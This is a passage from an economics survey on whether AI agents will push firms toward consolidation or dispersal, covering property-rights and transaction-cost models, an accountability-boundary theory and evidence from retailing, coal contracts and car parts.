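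Much of the fall from 3.11 to 1.24 comes from one assumption. In the equations, a café that headquarters owns but can't process adds nothing when its manager and headquarters work together without the others. A real headquarters would probably let that café carry on as before. If it can, the condition becomes

λ > 1 + (N/K) × α(N + 1)/(N − 1),

and extra processing capacity matters much less.

| Cafés that headquarters can process, out of ten | λ must exceed, in the original model | λ must exceed, if the other cafés carry on as before |
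|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 3.11 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

With this change, many businesses would already have met the condition before AI, so AI would tip fewer of them toward central ownership.

AI could also raise α. A café manager whose agent handles the accounts, purchasing and advertising can achieve more without headquarters. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while headquarters can process all ten cafés, the required λ rises from 1.24 to 1.61. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede a similar point, that if headquarters' own knowledge becomes transferable, local managers can have it too, which can favor local ownership. A café owner might, for example, rent a model that forecasts demand as well as the chain's system does. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect central ownership to win where λ is high and α is low, but agents seem likely to change α.

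They also argue that a headquarters reduces the number of communication links, since each unit needs to connect only to the center. Klein and Wieczorek's shared protocol reduces links in the same way without common ownership, so this part of the argument doesn't support either side.

### Copying what one agent learns

Hadfield and Koh also argue that AI agents could make each additional unit cheaper for a firm to produce than the one before, which would let the biggest producer undercut its rivals. Agents generate data as they work, and the firm can use that data to improve them. People learn on the job too, but more data eventually stops helping them, and new recruits have to learn much of what their colleagues already know. Agents may keep improving, and a firm can copy an improvement to all of them.

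Suppose an insurer's cost per claim falls by 10% each time the number of claims doubles. An insurer with eight times as many claims as its rival would then have a cost per claim about 27% lower, which would be a large advantage in a business where customers compare prices.

This favors large insurers only if the improvement stays inside the firm that produced it. If the insurer rents its agents from a developer that learns from all its customers, smaller rivals benefit as well. A specialist that assesses claims for a hundred insurers might handle more claims than any one of them, and so become cheaper than their own departments. Falling marginal costs would then concentrate claims assessment in fewer firms, but insurers would do less of it themselves.

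Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge their capabilities or split them up. In the model, as the cost of organizing falls, the economy moves suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. If the model is right, several years without much change in firm boundaries would not be strong evidence against consolidation.

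The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay about companies in which AIs do every job. Such a company could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that works well together. Copies of the chief executive could replace the middle managers. The copies would send what they learned to a central model, giving it information about every customer conversation and engineering decision in the company.

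Patel asks why such a company would pay another firm's markup when it could copy the workers it needs. This is a direct argument for vertical integration, unlike Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's predictions. In the make-or-buy inequality, the in-house cost m would fall to little more than the price of computing. But suppliers could copy workers too, and competition among them would push down the price p. Patel also notes that data would remain scarce. General Motors could hire or copy engineers as good as Tesla's, but it wouldn't have Tesla's self-driving model or the driving data behind it. A company without such data might have to buy from one that has it.

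The essay cites Coase's idea that firms grow when their internal transaction costs fall, but doesn't consider that the cost of using markets may also fall. Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. He expects much larger firms, but not necessarily a single one, because a company's internal plans can become unrealistic unless market profits and losses correct them. He also expects shareholders to have more trouble controlling a chief executive who knows everything about the company.

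Companies are still far from sharing knowledge in this way. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports hearing from executives at several large companies that had adopted AI aggressively that a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive, and the rest of the organization was struggling to coordinate with them. A company that gives 10,000 people a powerful AI, Mollick writes, "simply has 10,000 private AI accounts". So far, this gives large companies no particular advantage. Three people who can do the work of a department might also do it as an independent supplier.

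Research on inventors supports the idea that sharing knowledge favors large firms, though it isn't about AI. Teams now produce over 80% of US patents, up from 45% in 1976, and inventors are increasingly concentrated in large firms. Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang (2026), in *Ideas and Firm Dynamics*, explain this with a model in which inventors team up only with colleagues, so a large firm offers more good matches. They suggest that matches have become more valuable because knowledge has become more specialized. AI could weaken this advantage if an inventor at a small firm can get the missing expertise from an agent.

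### Why the effect on firm size depends on how capable AI is

Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, find that AI can make firms either smaller or larger. In their model, workers try to solve problems and pass the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable colleague, called a solver. Each request for help takes up a share h of the solver's time. If workers can solve a share z of problems themselves, one solver can support

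n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. With h at 0.5, a solver can support five workers who solve 60% of their problems, or ten who solve 80%.

"Basic" AI knows about as much as people who were workers before AI arrived. It takes over routine work, and the most knowledgeable workers become solvers. These new solvers know less than the old ones, and the remaining workers need more help, so the largest and smallest firms both produce less. "Advanced" AI knows as much as people who were solvers before AI arrived. The least knowledgeable solvers return to routine work, and the largest and smallest firms both produce more.

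In the paper's illustration, h is 0.5 and people's knowledge is spread evenly. By the model's formulas, the largest firm produces about 8.5 units before AI. This falls to about 3.5 with an AI that solves 42.5% of problems, and rises to about 13.3 with one that solves 85%. If the AI is advanced enough, the largest firms by output each consist of one person supervising AI agents.

In this model, firms can become larger without becoming fewer. In a simulated population of 100 million people, the number of firms with a solver rises from 23.6 million before AI to 29.3 million with advanced AI, or to 46.7 million with basic AI. The model's results also differ from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's view of who decides, because workers in the largest firms solve more problems without asking anyone above them, although many of those workers are now AI agents.

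These results assume that every firm can rent the same AI, that computing power is plentiful and that no firm has more than two layers. The model leaves out the possibility that a company has data its rivals lack, which is central to Patel's argument. It also leaves out physical assets and hold-up, so it explains how large teams become but not which stages of production a firm should own.

### What could keep decisions local

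Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede several limits to their argument, including latency, the time a message takes to arrive. A trading program or a military drone may have to respond within milliseconds, and a rover on Mars can't wait minutes for instructions from Earth. But latency limits how far a firm can centralize decisions, not how much it can own. NASA, for example, owns its rovers even though they have to act on their own.

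Some knowledge may also be hard to codify. AI systems learn common cases well but can fail on rare ones. This is a problem in medicine, where a radiologist's experience with unusual scans can matter most. Idiosyncratic tastes can be just as hard to predict. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these gaps to shrink as AI improves, though they think local decisions may have an advantage during the transition, when conditions change quickly.

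The law may limit consolidation too. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling data, and some professions require a licensed person to take part in decisions. People may also want a human judge or therapist even if no law requires one.

Contracts will probably stay incomplete even when machines write them, because agents create situations that nobody planned for. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that a local agent may therefore need its own right to decide what to do when something unforeseen happens. This concession matters for firm boundaries because, in Hart's theory, that right comes with ownership.

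The model assumes that AI gives headquarters more information and more capacity to process it, but that no contract can reward a manager's investment. If agents could record and verify the hours a manager spent learning about local tastes, a contract could pay for them, and it would matter less who owned the café. The model therefore leaves out much of what Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do. Klein and Wieczorek's equation, by contrast, leaves out the integrated firm. Neither model can be used to determine whether the cost of managing or the cost of contracting will fall further.

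Chatterji and colleagues think very capable AI would force economists to reconsider Williamson's and Hart's theories, partly because opportunism might matter less when machines carry out most transactions. They don't predict which way firm boundaries will move. Companies sometimes avoid outsourcing because a supplier might learn their secrets, but keeping work in-house protects those secrets less if a rival's AI can work them out. Large companies may have better access to computing power and AI developers, while new ones have no old procedures to rebuild. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the chapter came out, though OpenAI did not support the work.

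Copying agents also creates a risk that Patel's essay largely leaves out. Ten café managers who each guess tomorrow's demand will make different mistakes, many of which will cancel out, whereas ten copies of one agent may all make the same mistake. Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors could spread through a whole economy, and point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Separate firms that rent the same model would share this risk, so breaking up a large company would not necessarily remove it.

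### The evidence from retailing

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest example of central control is Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain. In the 1980s it installed a system that used forecasts of customer traffic to tell each store's managers when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level", said Debbi Fields, a co-founder. The system shows that information technology can move decisions to headquarters, but it did not change which stages of production the chain owned.

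Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. It began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its Retail Link system was generating replenishment orders for each store. Managers at headquarters chose what every store would stock and negotiated with manufacturers. The technology that centralized these decisions also made it easier for Walmart to work with separately owned suppliers. Walmart still bought most of its goods from those manufacturers, and Retail Link gave them live sales data.

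Large retailers' share of the US market has grown. Single-store businesses accounted for about half of US retail sales and employment in 1977 and about a third in 2007. The four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research by Smith and Ocampo that attributes most of the rise in national concentration since 1990 to chains expanding into new areas. These findings are evidence of larger firms and a more concentrated industry, but a chain that opens stores in another state doesn't take over any stage of production its suppliers used to own.

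Private equity firms have also bought up many small businesses in the same line of work, from optometrists to car washes. Purchases that add to a company they already own rose from 43% of their buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. These purchases, too, are mostly what Coase called combinations rather than vertical integration.

Most of this happened before generative AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. They also cite econometric studies that link spending on information technology to larger firms and more concentrated industries. The retail figures alone are not enough to separate the effect of technology from other advantages of large chains, such as cheaper purchasing.

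They list franchising among the centralized business models that have spread through retailing, but their own model counts a café that belongs to its manager as decentralized ownership. In a typical franchise, a local owner invests in the store and follows the franchiser's rules, so franchisers have centralized many decisions by contract without owning the stores.

Franchise chains could therefore be a useful test. If AI shifts ownership as the model predicts, chains that adopt it should start buying stores back from franchisees, beginning where stores depend heavily on one another and a store would struggle without the brand. If chains use AI to write more detailed instructions but leave ownership unchanged, decisions will have become more centralized without changing the boundary of the firm.

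## The view that responsibility will hold firm boundaries in place

An AI agent can hand a lawyer's research to another company within seconds, but the lawyer who files the brief with a court is still responsible for it, including any false citations. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, base a theory of firm boundaries on this difference between handing over work and handing over responsibility. They accept that agents make it cheaper to buy work from other firms and expect this to break up many services that companies now buy as a package. But where somebody has to defend the result, they expect the evidence, review and responsibility to stay together in one organization.

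The theory distinguishes the interface boundary from the accountability boundary. The interface boundary is where a user makes a request and where the request is routed to a tool or supplier. The accountability boundary surrounds the party that must produce evidence for an output, sign it off and answer for it. If an insurer's customers start filing claims through a general-purpose assistant, the interface boundary moves to the assistant's developer, but the accountability boundary stays with the insurer because it still has to justify each refusal.

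### The advice to "go headless"

The theory grew out of a choice now facing companies that sell AI products for one field, such as accounting, law or health care (Hydari and Muzaffar, *Going Headless?*). Besides producing an output, these products collect approvals and keep the records that make the output defensible. As general-purpose agents take over much of the workflow, founders and investors advise these companies to "go headless", which means giving up their own user interface and workflow and offering their expertise as a service that agents can call.

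The advice has some appeal because an agent's developer may reach hundreds of millions of users, far more than a specialist could alone, and the specialist's engineers can focus on its expertise. Hydari and Muzaffar think the advice is right for some companies and destructive for others. A company that sells data extracted from forms loses little by giving up its screen. But an audit product's screen may be where reviewers look at the evidence, deal with exceptions and sign. A manager deciding what to give up may mistake these steps for ordinary workflow features.

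Going headless also leaves a specialist more exposed to the orchestrator's power to favor other suppliers. Most of these companies connect through open protocols without negotiating a contract, so they can't hold the orchestrator's developer to any promise. Even featured partners are exposed. Wolfram, which makes mathematics software, worked with OpenAI on a ChatGPT plugin in 2023, and OpenAI later discontinued plugins.

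### What makes an output defensible

Hydari and Muzaffar call whatever lets an organization defend an AI-supported output afterward "accountability assets", including evidence records, review procedures, professional sign-off and a clear assignment of responsibility. Some are software, such as a log that nobody can alter, while others are routines or rights, such as a junior reviewer's right to send a case to a senior colleague.

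Hydari and Muzaffar distinguish the value of a finished task from the value of being able to rely on it. A model may summarize a contract perfectly, but a company that has to justify a decision based on the summary also needs to know which clauses it came from and who checked it. In some fields, nearly all the value lies in being able to rely on the work. They argue, for example, that an audit conclusion without supporting documents is worth nothing.

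Agents make the evidence harder to keep. An agent can call different tools on different days for the same request, so a copy of the output doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. The record also has to cover the tools the agent called and the choices it made.

The argument about who will own these assets comes from the economist David Teece, who observed in 1986 that the profits from an invention often go to whoever controls the things needed to sell it. EMI developed the CT scanner, but companies such as General Electric and Siemens had the factories, hospital sales staff and service networks to build a larger business from it. Hydari and Muzaffar expect something similar with AI. If any competitor can get a decent first draft from a general model, the draft will earn little, and the money will go to whoever has the records and the signature that make it usable.

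They add an argument about investment that follows Hart's. A developer can use the same planning software in accounting, law and many other fields, so the developer has a strong reason to improve it. Audit records are of no use in a hospital, so a company that specializes in audits has much more reason to invest in them than the developer of a general-purpose agent, provided the company can keep the gains. If the developer controls the records instead, perhaps nobody will invest enough in them.

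### Three strategies

Hydari and Muzaffar classify each piece of work by two properties. Verification cost is what it takes to establish that an output is correct, complete and fit to act on. Responsibility transferability is how far a contract, professional rule or operating arrangement can shift responsibility for the output to another organization.

If checking is cheap and responsibility can move, they expect a component strategy, in which agents buy the work from whichever supplier does it best. If either condition fails, they expect an integrated strategy, in which one organization keeps control of the accountability assets. If a service includes both kinds of work, they expect a dual-track strategy that sells the first kind separately and keeps the rest together.

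| Work | Cost of checking | Can responsibility move? | Expected strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from documents | Low | Yes | Component |
| Finding legal authorities | Low | Yes | Component |
| Audit evidence and sign-off | High | No | Integrated |
| Clinical decision support | High | No | Integrated |
| Drafting and filing legal documents | Low to moderate for the draft, high for the filing | Not for the filing | Dual-track |
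| Scoring and approving suppliers | Moderate for the score, high for the approval | Not for the approval | Dual-track |

Document extraction is the simplest case. An agent reads invoices and records each one's supplier, date and amount. The buyer can check a sample against the originals, and software can reject impossible dates. The vendor can promise a level of accuracy and redo work that falls short. Several general models can already do the task, so a specialist vendor mainly worries that its service will become a cheap commodity.

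In an audit, AI can retrieve invoices, compare contracts, flag odd transactions and draft the working papers. A different company could supply each step. But the auditor's conclusion depends on whether the evidence is good enough, which errors are large enough to matter and who reviewed the work. American auditing standards require documents that support the conclusion. Hydari and Muzaffar therefore expect audit firms to buy some of the computing but to keep the evidence, the review and the signature in their own systems.

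Legal drafting falls in between. A draft can come from any supplier, because a lawyer reads and edits it before using it and is responsible for the final text however it was produced. Filing the document, though, commits the client to a position, and the lawyer has duties to the court that no supplier can take over. The filed text would therefore still need the lawyer's judgment, even if it matched the purchased draft word for word.

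The pattern also appears outside the professions. Walmart uses an AI system to negotiate with some suppliers. According to published accounts that Hydari and Muzaffar cite, the system conducts the conversation, while the company sets the limits of the negotiation, decides when a person takes over and controls approval.

These examples also show that an activity can count as "integrated" even when much of the work crosses firm boundaries. A listed company can't audit its own accounts and must buy the audit from outside, so integration here means that the audit firm both holds the evidence and signs the audit. The audit firm may buy most of its data analysis from other companies and still count as integrated, as long as it controls the records. The same arrangement would appear as dispersal in statistics on purchases between firms. The theory predicts which activities will remain under one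 organization's control, but not how large that organization will be or how much of the work its own staff and agents will do.

### When responsibility favors doing the work in-house

Hydari and Muzaffar give no equation, but an extension of the earlier make-or-buy comparison makes their argument easier to examine. Suppose that buying one task costs

p + t + c + (1 − s)eL

where p is the supplier's price, t the transaction cost apart from checking, c the cost of checking the output, e the chance that an error gets through, L the loss it causes, and s the share of that loss that the supplier bears. Agents mainly lower p and t. The figures below, in dollars, are invented.

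| | Data from one invoice | One court filing |
|---|---|---|
| Price and transaction cost (p + t) | Falls from 3 to 1 | Falls from 300 to 100 |
| Checking (c) | 0.20 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss the buyer keeps | 0.1 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.02 | 1 × 0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000 |
| Total | Falls from 3.22 to 1.22 | Falls from 3,300 to 3,100 |

When the price and the transaction cost both fall by two-thirds, the total falls by 62% for the invoice but only 6% for the filing, so a law firm has much less reason to change how it handles filings.

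But in-house work also needs checking, and in-house mistakes also cause losses. If a law firm can't pass on responsibility and bears the whole loss either way, buying work from outside suppliers loses one advantage, but in-house work doesn't become cheaper. In-house work gains an advantage only if the firm's own people and agents make fewer mistakes than outside suppliers, or if the firm can check their work more cheaply.

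Hydari and Muzaffar expect checking to be cheaper in-house because much of the evidence has to be collected during the work, and an orchestrator can't reconstruct it later. This argument is convincing for an audit, where a reviewer needs to know what the team looked at and why it dismissed a suspicious payment. It is weaker where a supplier can agree to keep the same records and open them to the buyer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's caution also applies, since in-house work can be just as hard to observe.

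### Rules that nobody owns

Suppose an insurance employee tells an agent to send any claim above $5,000 from a new customer to a supervisor. That instruction is a business rule. If it were part of the insurer's claims software, somebody would have approved and tested it, and kept a record of earlier versions. As a sentence in an agent's instructions, it may have no owner, history or tests. When the insurer raises the official limit to $8,000, the agent may keep applying the old one.

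Hydari and Muzaffar call the accumulated burden of such rules "rule debt", after "technical debt", a programmers' term for the extra work that a quick fix creates later. The company eventually has to find the rules, assign each one an owner, record their versions, test them and bring them into line with official policy. It must also watch for changes in how agents apply them. Until it does, an internal auditor reviewing an old decision may find no copy of the instructions the agent followed.

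Hydari and Muzaffar say rule debt builds up fastest when a company buys work as a component but someone still has to answer for it. The outside agent applies the rules and the customer remains responsible for the decisions, but neither supplier maintains the rules, so the customer has to do work that an integrated product used to do. As this extra work becomes visible, they expect some customers to return to integrated providers. They expect customers to ask for governed evidence and review first, and perhaps to keep buying the underlying work from outside.

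Rule debt can build up without outsourcing, because employees can write careless instructions for agents that their own company runs. A company with a good register of instructions could also buy from twenty suppliers without much rule debt. Hydari and Muzaffar accept that good governance limits the problem, and suggest that suppliers could sell such registers. Rule debt is therefore a strong argument for treating instructions as official policy, but a weaker one for keeping work within a single firm.

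### A theory without measurements

Hydari and Muzaffar have not tested any of these predictions. They chose the six cases in the table for their contrast and assigned the ratings themselves, so the cases illustrate the theory but do not support it. There are no figures for how fast rule debt grows or how much customers will pay for evidence and sign-off. Muzaffar works at the company Ensi.ai, and part of the argument is also sales advice. One of the four principles in *Going Headless?* is that providers of integrated software should present rule debt as a cost that their product prevents.

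They do suggest ways to test the theory. Researchers could record how many hours an expert needs to verify an output, read contracts to see who pays when something goes wrong, and count the undocumented instructions that turn up in compliance audits. They could then see whether companies buy less from outside where checking takes longer, or where contracts leave more of the responsibility with the buyer. Researchers would have to rate the work before looking at who does it. Otherwise they could easily explain any task that stayed in-house by saying its responsibility must have been hard to transfer.

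The theory is also limited to cases where somebody will have to defend the output, so it has little bearing on brainstorming, commodity goods or customers who don't care how an answer came about.

### If checking becomes cheap, or responsibility moves

AI may lower the cost of checking along with other costs. Hydari and Muzaffar reply that this depends on why checking is expensive. They expect it to get cheaper where the right tools haven't been built yet, but to stay expensive where it requires clinical, legal or audit judgment.

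The second half of that reply depends on an assumption about what AI will be unable to do. An agent with the judgment of a senior auditor could presumably review an audit as well as conduct one. The buyer would still need a reason to trust the reviewing agent, especially if it runs on the same model as the agent it is checking and tends to make the same mistakes. And if a rule requires a named professional to sign, using an agent to check the work saves that person time, but they are still responsible for it.

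Insurance could make responsibility easier to trade. A certified and insured supplier can offer to pay for its mistakes, so the buyer has less need to check every output. Hydari and Muzaffar accept this and call the result a component strategy with assurance. They expect it to spread as certification, warranties and insurance develop.

Insurance can cover financial liability more easily than it can take over duties. A lawyer's insurer can compensate a client, but it can't take the lawyer's place before a disciplinary board. Insurers may also hesitate to cover thousands of suppliers that rent the same model, since one fault in the model could produce thousands of claims at once. They would probably ask for detailed records before paying. In that case, accountability assets would still matter, but insurers might decide what those assets contain.

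Suppliers' guarantees could also favor large firms, a possibility that Hydari and Muzaffar don't develop. A guarantee is worth only what the supplier can pay. A three-person company can't credibly promise to cover a $10 million loss from its own funds, so buyers who insist on such promises may turn to bigger suppliers unless an insurer backs the small ones. Guarantees could then make responsibility easier to trade while also concentrating the industry.

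Legislators and regulators can also change who is responsible. Hydari and Muzaffar's example is robo-advice, in which software recommends investments. American regulators let it grow under existing rules for registered investment advisers, and in 2017 their staff issued guidance on disclosure, questions to clients, supervision of the algorithms and compliance. This shows that a law can accommodate automated work, but it is weaker evidence that responsibility moves between firms, because a registered adviser remained answerable throughout. After a serious failure, regulators might instead require a person to review each decision, which would push work back toward integration.

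### Many small firms and a few giant owners

The predictions of dispersal and consolidation could both come true. Asirvatham and Mokski's *The future of the firm* forecasts many more small firms alongside giant AI holding companies. Both work at OpenAI, which published the essay on its *Intelligence Age* blog on October 28, 2026, but they write in a personal capacity. Park's Korean summary, *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까* (2026), describes the essay as an opinion piece that draws on the economics literature and contains no new data or experiments.

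Asirvatham and Mokski consider a transition period in which people and AI work in the same company. They describe three places where AI could enter the organization chart. It could go beneath each employee, so that an accountant hands the spreadsheets to agents and does work that resembles his boss's old job. It could go beside employees, with a manager adding a whole team of agents to the human teams. Or it could go between executives and staff, collecting information for the executives, which would centralize decisions. They expect parts of all three to happen.

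They mainly argue that the people who already do a narrow task will be the first to adopt an AI tool for it, because the tool has to fit into their existing work. They also argue that AI that can run an entire function is harder to build but easier for a company to adopt, because an executive can put it to work directly and it can learn how the company operates.

These scenarios describe work inside companies, but they fit both halves of the forecast. An employee who directs a full staff of agents might leave and do the same work independently, if clients will accept one person's signature. An executive whose AI can follow many businesses at once might buy more of them, much as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect.

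A holding company mainly owns other companies. If the holding companies in the forecast own the small firms, a count of registered firms would suggest dispersal, while a count of owners would suggest consolidation. Under Hart's theory, owners are the ones to count because they hold the residual control rights. The two counts already differ where private equity firms have bought up optometry practices.

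A forecast that both outcomes will happen is also hard to refute without a test for each. A reasonable test would be whether the number of independently owned small firms and the largest owners' share of output both rise. If the large owners hold most of the small firms, the result is consolidation, even if the number of companies grows.

### Where the views part

People disagree about which costs agents will lower faster. Klein and Wieczorek expect buying to gain the most in fields where rules and tools change quickly, while Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect large organizations to gain the most from moving knowledge to headquarters. Hydari and Muzaffar separate the cost of finding and connecting suppliers, which agents already reduce, from the cost of checking and defending what suppliers deliver. A company could get quotes from a thousand suppliers for almost nothing and still use only the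 two whose work it knows how to check. Researchers couldn't see this in data on total purchasing costs, so they need to measure the two costs separately and compare them with the cost of doing and checking the same work in-house.

They also disagree about whether agents with different owners can trust each other. Shahidi and colleagues think that verified identities and records of past dealings could do much to establish that trust. Smith suspects that checking will become so expensive that companies will prefer to keep work in-house. Hydari and Muzaffar's theory sets a stricter requirement for work that somebody must defend, because the buyer needs to know how the supplier's agent reached its answer, which the supplier may want to keep secret. Common ownership removes this conflict, although it doesn't make the agents more reliable.

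The remaining dispute is whether responsibility can be traded. If suppliers can take it on and pay for their mistakes, even difficult professional work could become a component that firms buy, and the choice between making and buying would depend mostly on cost. If they can't, firms will keep forming around the people and organizations allowed to sign off on the work, and those firms could be large or small. An early sign that responsibility is becoming tradable would be liability caps in AI suppliers' contracts rising toward the losses that their mistakes can cause.

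## How well transaction cost theory has predicted firm boundaries

All the forecasts so far draw on theories that economists have been testing since the early 1980s. Most of the tests are about which inputs a firm makes and which it buys, and transaction cost theory predicts those choices well. Forecasting the effects of AI agents also requires estimating how many activities will move when costs fall, and few of the tests help with that.

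### Car parts, aerospace parts and later studies

*Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry* (1982) examined which components General Motors and Ford made themselves. Monteverde and Teece argue that when an outside supplier develops a part, its engineers learn things about the part that nobody else knows, which makes the supplier expensive to replace. A carmaker that foresees this problem will keep such parts in-house. They call the supplier's position "an exploitable first-mover advantage" in a conclusion reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers* (2022).

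They measured this know-how by the engineering effort that went into designing each component. The carmakers were more likely to make a part themselves if it had taken more effort to design, or if only one firm could use it.

Scott Masten ran a similar test on aerospace parts in 1984. *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, a review of the evidence by Lafontaine and Slade (2007), reports that in-house production was more likely for parts that were highly specialized and for parts that the firm itself classed as complex. Masten was also one of the few researchers to test the two properties together. His results supported the theory that a specialized part causes trouble mainly when its contract is incomplete, and that complete contracts are harder to write for complex parts.

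The review sorts the studies by kind of asset specificity. The table counts its results, where a "clear" effect is one that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| What ties the partners together | Example of a measure | Results | Clearly more integration | Clearly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized equipment or parts | How specialized a part is | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Know-how | Engineering effort | 7 | 6 | 1 |
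| Capacity built for one buyer | Whether only one firm uses a part | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Location | A power plant at a coal mine | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Timing | Importance of on-time delivery | 4 | 3 | 0 |

This is a good record, although the 22 results come from fewer than 22 studies. The review also counts Monteverde and Teece's engineering effort a second time, as a measure of complexity. Its tables give the direction of each effect but not its size, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate how much more a firm would buy from suppliers if an input became less specialized.

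Large airlines leave many short routes to regional partners, some of which they own and some of which they hire. A storm can force an airline to rearrange its flights within hours, and no contract lists every possible rearrangement. Silke Forbes and Mara Lederman found that airlines were more likely to own the partner on routes that involved a major hub and on routes where weather was a bigger problem. This finding fits the theory, but it doesn't show whether the partners that airlines owned coped better with storms. If the companies' AI agents could agree on a new schedule in seconds, ownership would matter less, unless the partner used the storm to demand more money.

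### What happened when coal became easier to replace

Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal mines and American power companies and found that contracts were longer where investments tied to the relationship were more important. Crocker and Masten (1996) list three sources of this effect: physical assets such as equipment, a shared location, and capacity dedicated to one partner.

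In *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001) mostly confirmed transaction cost theory's predictions with contracts from Wyoming. But mines that had dedicated more capacity to a buyer signed shorter contracts, where the theory predicts longer ones.

Coal is an especially useful case because the specificity of plants to particular mines later fell. A 1980 law freed railways to set their own prices and choose their lines, so power plants could buy from more distant mines. A 1990 law let plants trade permits to emit sulfur dioxide, and many plants began blending coals or switching to kinds their boilers were not designed for. The average contract shortened from around 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 in the 1990s, according to Kosnik and Lange (2009).

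Other things changed over those years too. Kozhevnikova and Lange, in *Determinants of Contract Duration*, analyzed 1,914 contracts and linked the shorter terms to market-based regulation and the growth of spot markets, which handle one-off or short-term purchases. Plants located at a mine still signed longer contracts. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, compared changes across groups that a feature of the 1990 law affected differently, which makes it easier to separate cause from coincidence. Where specificity fell, contracts became shorter and more often had a fixed price.

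Plants that can burn several kinds of coal are perhaps the closest precedent for what agents might do to software and services, because a company whose agents can work with any supplier's format is in a similar position. But these studies measure contracts between separate companies, so they support the prediction that relationships will become shorter but don't show whether companies will own fewer stages of production.

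### When the two theories disagree

Transaction cost theory and Hart's property-rights theory can make opposite predictions about the same change, as Lafontaine and Slade show, but researchers have often treated a test of the first as a test of both.

Suppose a manufacturer and a supplier each invest before they bargain, and an investment of i costs i²/2. In the review's simple model, each side invests the average of what a unit of its investment adds if they reach a deal and what it adds if talks fail. Let a unit add 10 for either side with a deal. If talks fail, it adds 6 for the side that owns the supplier's plant and 2 for the other side. The owner then invests 8 and the other side 6, although their joint gain would be largest if each invested 10. Each shortfall reduces that gain by half its square, so the total loss is 2 + 8 = 10 whichever side owns the plant.

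If the supplier's investment instead adds 14 with a deal, but no more than before without one, it is more specific to this relationship, so transaction cost theory predicts that the manufacturer is more likely to buy the plant. But in the property-rights model, the loss is smaller if the supplier keeps the plant (16) than if the manufacturer buys it (20), because the supplier's investment now matters more and ownership gives the supplier a stronger reason to make it.

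Where the predictions of transaction cost theory and property-rights theory conflict for manufacturers and their suppliers, the evidence mostly favors transaction cost theory. One exception is a study of British manufacturing by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that manufacturers were less likely to own suppliers that spent more on research. Property-rights theory does much better in retailing and franchising. Chains own fewer of their outlets where the local operator's effort matters more, and own more where the brand is more valuable.

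Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café model is a property-rights model, so its predictions are better supported for store chains than for a carmaker's suppliers.

The evidence on uncertainty is similarly divided, so it only partly supports Klein and Wieczorek's prediction that firms will break up in fast-changing fields. Clothing manufacturers with frequent style changes made more of their inputs in-house, but footwear makers facing frequent changes in fashion were less likely to own the shops that sold their shoes. One explanation is that a shopkeeper's knowledge of customers becomes more valuable when tastes keep changing. If so, rapid change favors separate ownership where the outside party has knowledge worth investing in, but not everywhere.

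### How often hold-up happens

The best-known example of hold-up is General Motors' takeover of Fisher Body, which economists still argue about. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, and in 1926 it took full ownership of the company. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that hold-up was the reason. The exclusive contract protected Fisher, which had to invest in equipment for General Motors' designs. But the contract based the price on Fisher's costs plus a percentage, and demand for closed bodies then grew much faster than expected. In their account, Fisher gained by keeping its costs high and refused to build plants close to General Motors' own, so General Motors bought it.

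Coase rejected this account in 2000 after going back to the historical record. General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher's shares since 1919. *Contracting on time* summarizes the terms Coase reported, which also gave the Fisher brothers a share of profits, half of the voting rights for five years, and jobs for five or seven years. Coase found no evidence that Fisher had chosen bad locations or inflated its costs, and concluded that General Motors wanted the brothers more involved in its wider business. Klein replied that the contract had worked at first and the hold-up came around 1925, over a plant General Motors wanted in Flint, Michigan.

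The 60% stake makes the original story harder to believe, since Fisher would have been exploiting its own majority shareholder. But the stake doesn't settle the dispute, because the brothers' voting rights limited what that shareholder could do. Lafontaine and Slade left the case out of their tables because most of the articles about it are qualitative.

Cable television shows why a single case is a poor guide to how common a problem is. In 1970 Oakland, California, invited bids for a 15-year contract to run its cable system. Williamson documented what followed, including misleading bids, disputes over price and quality, and a city that could not or would not replace the operator. Crocker and Masten's review also covers later studies with larger samples. Robin Prager studied 92 communities in Massachusetts and found that winning bidders did not systematically break their promises. Mark Zupan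 compared 59 renewed contracts with 66 new ones to see whether established operators had used their position to get better terms. The two groups differed clearly on only two of the six terms he examined.

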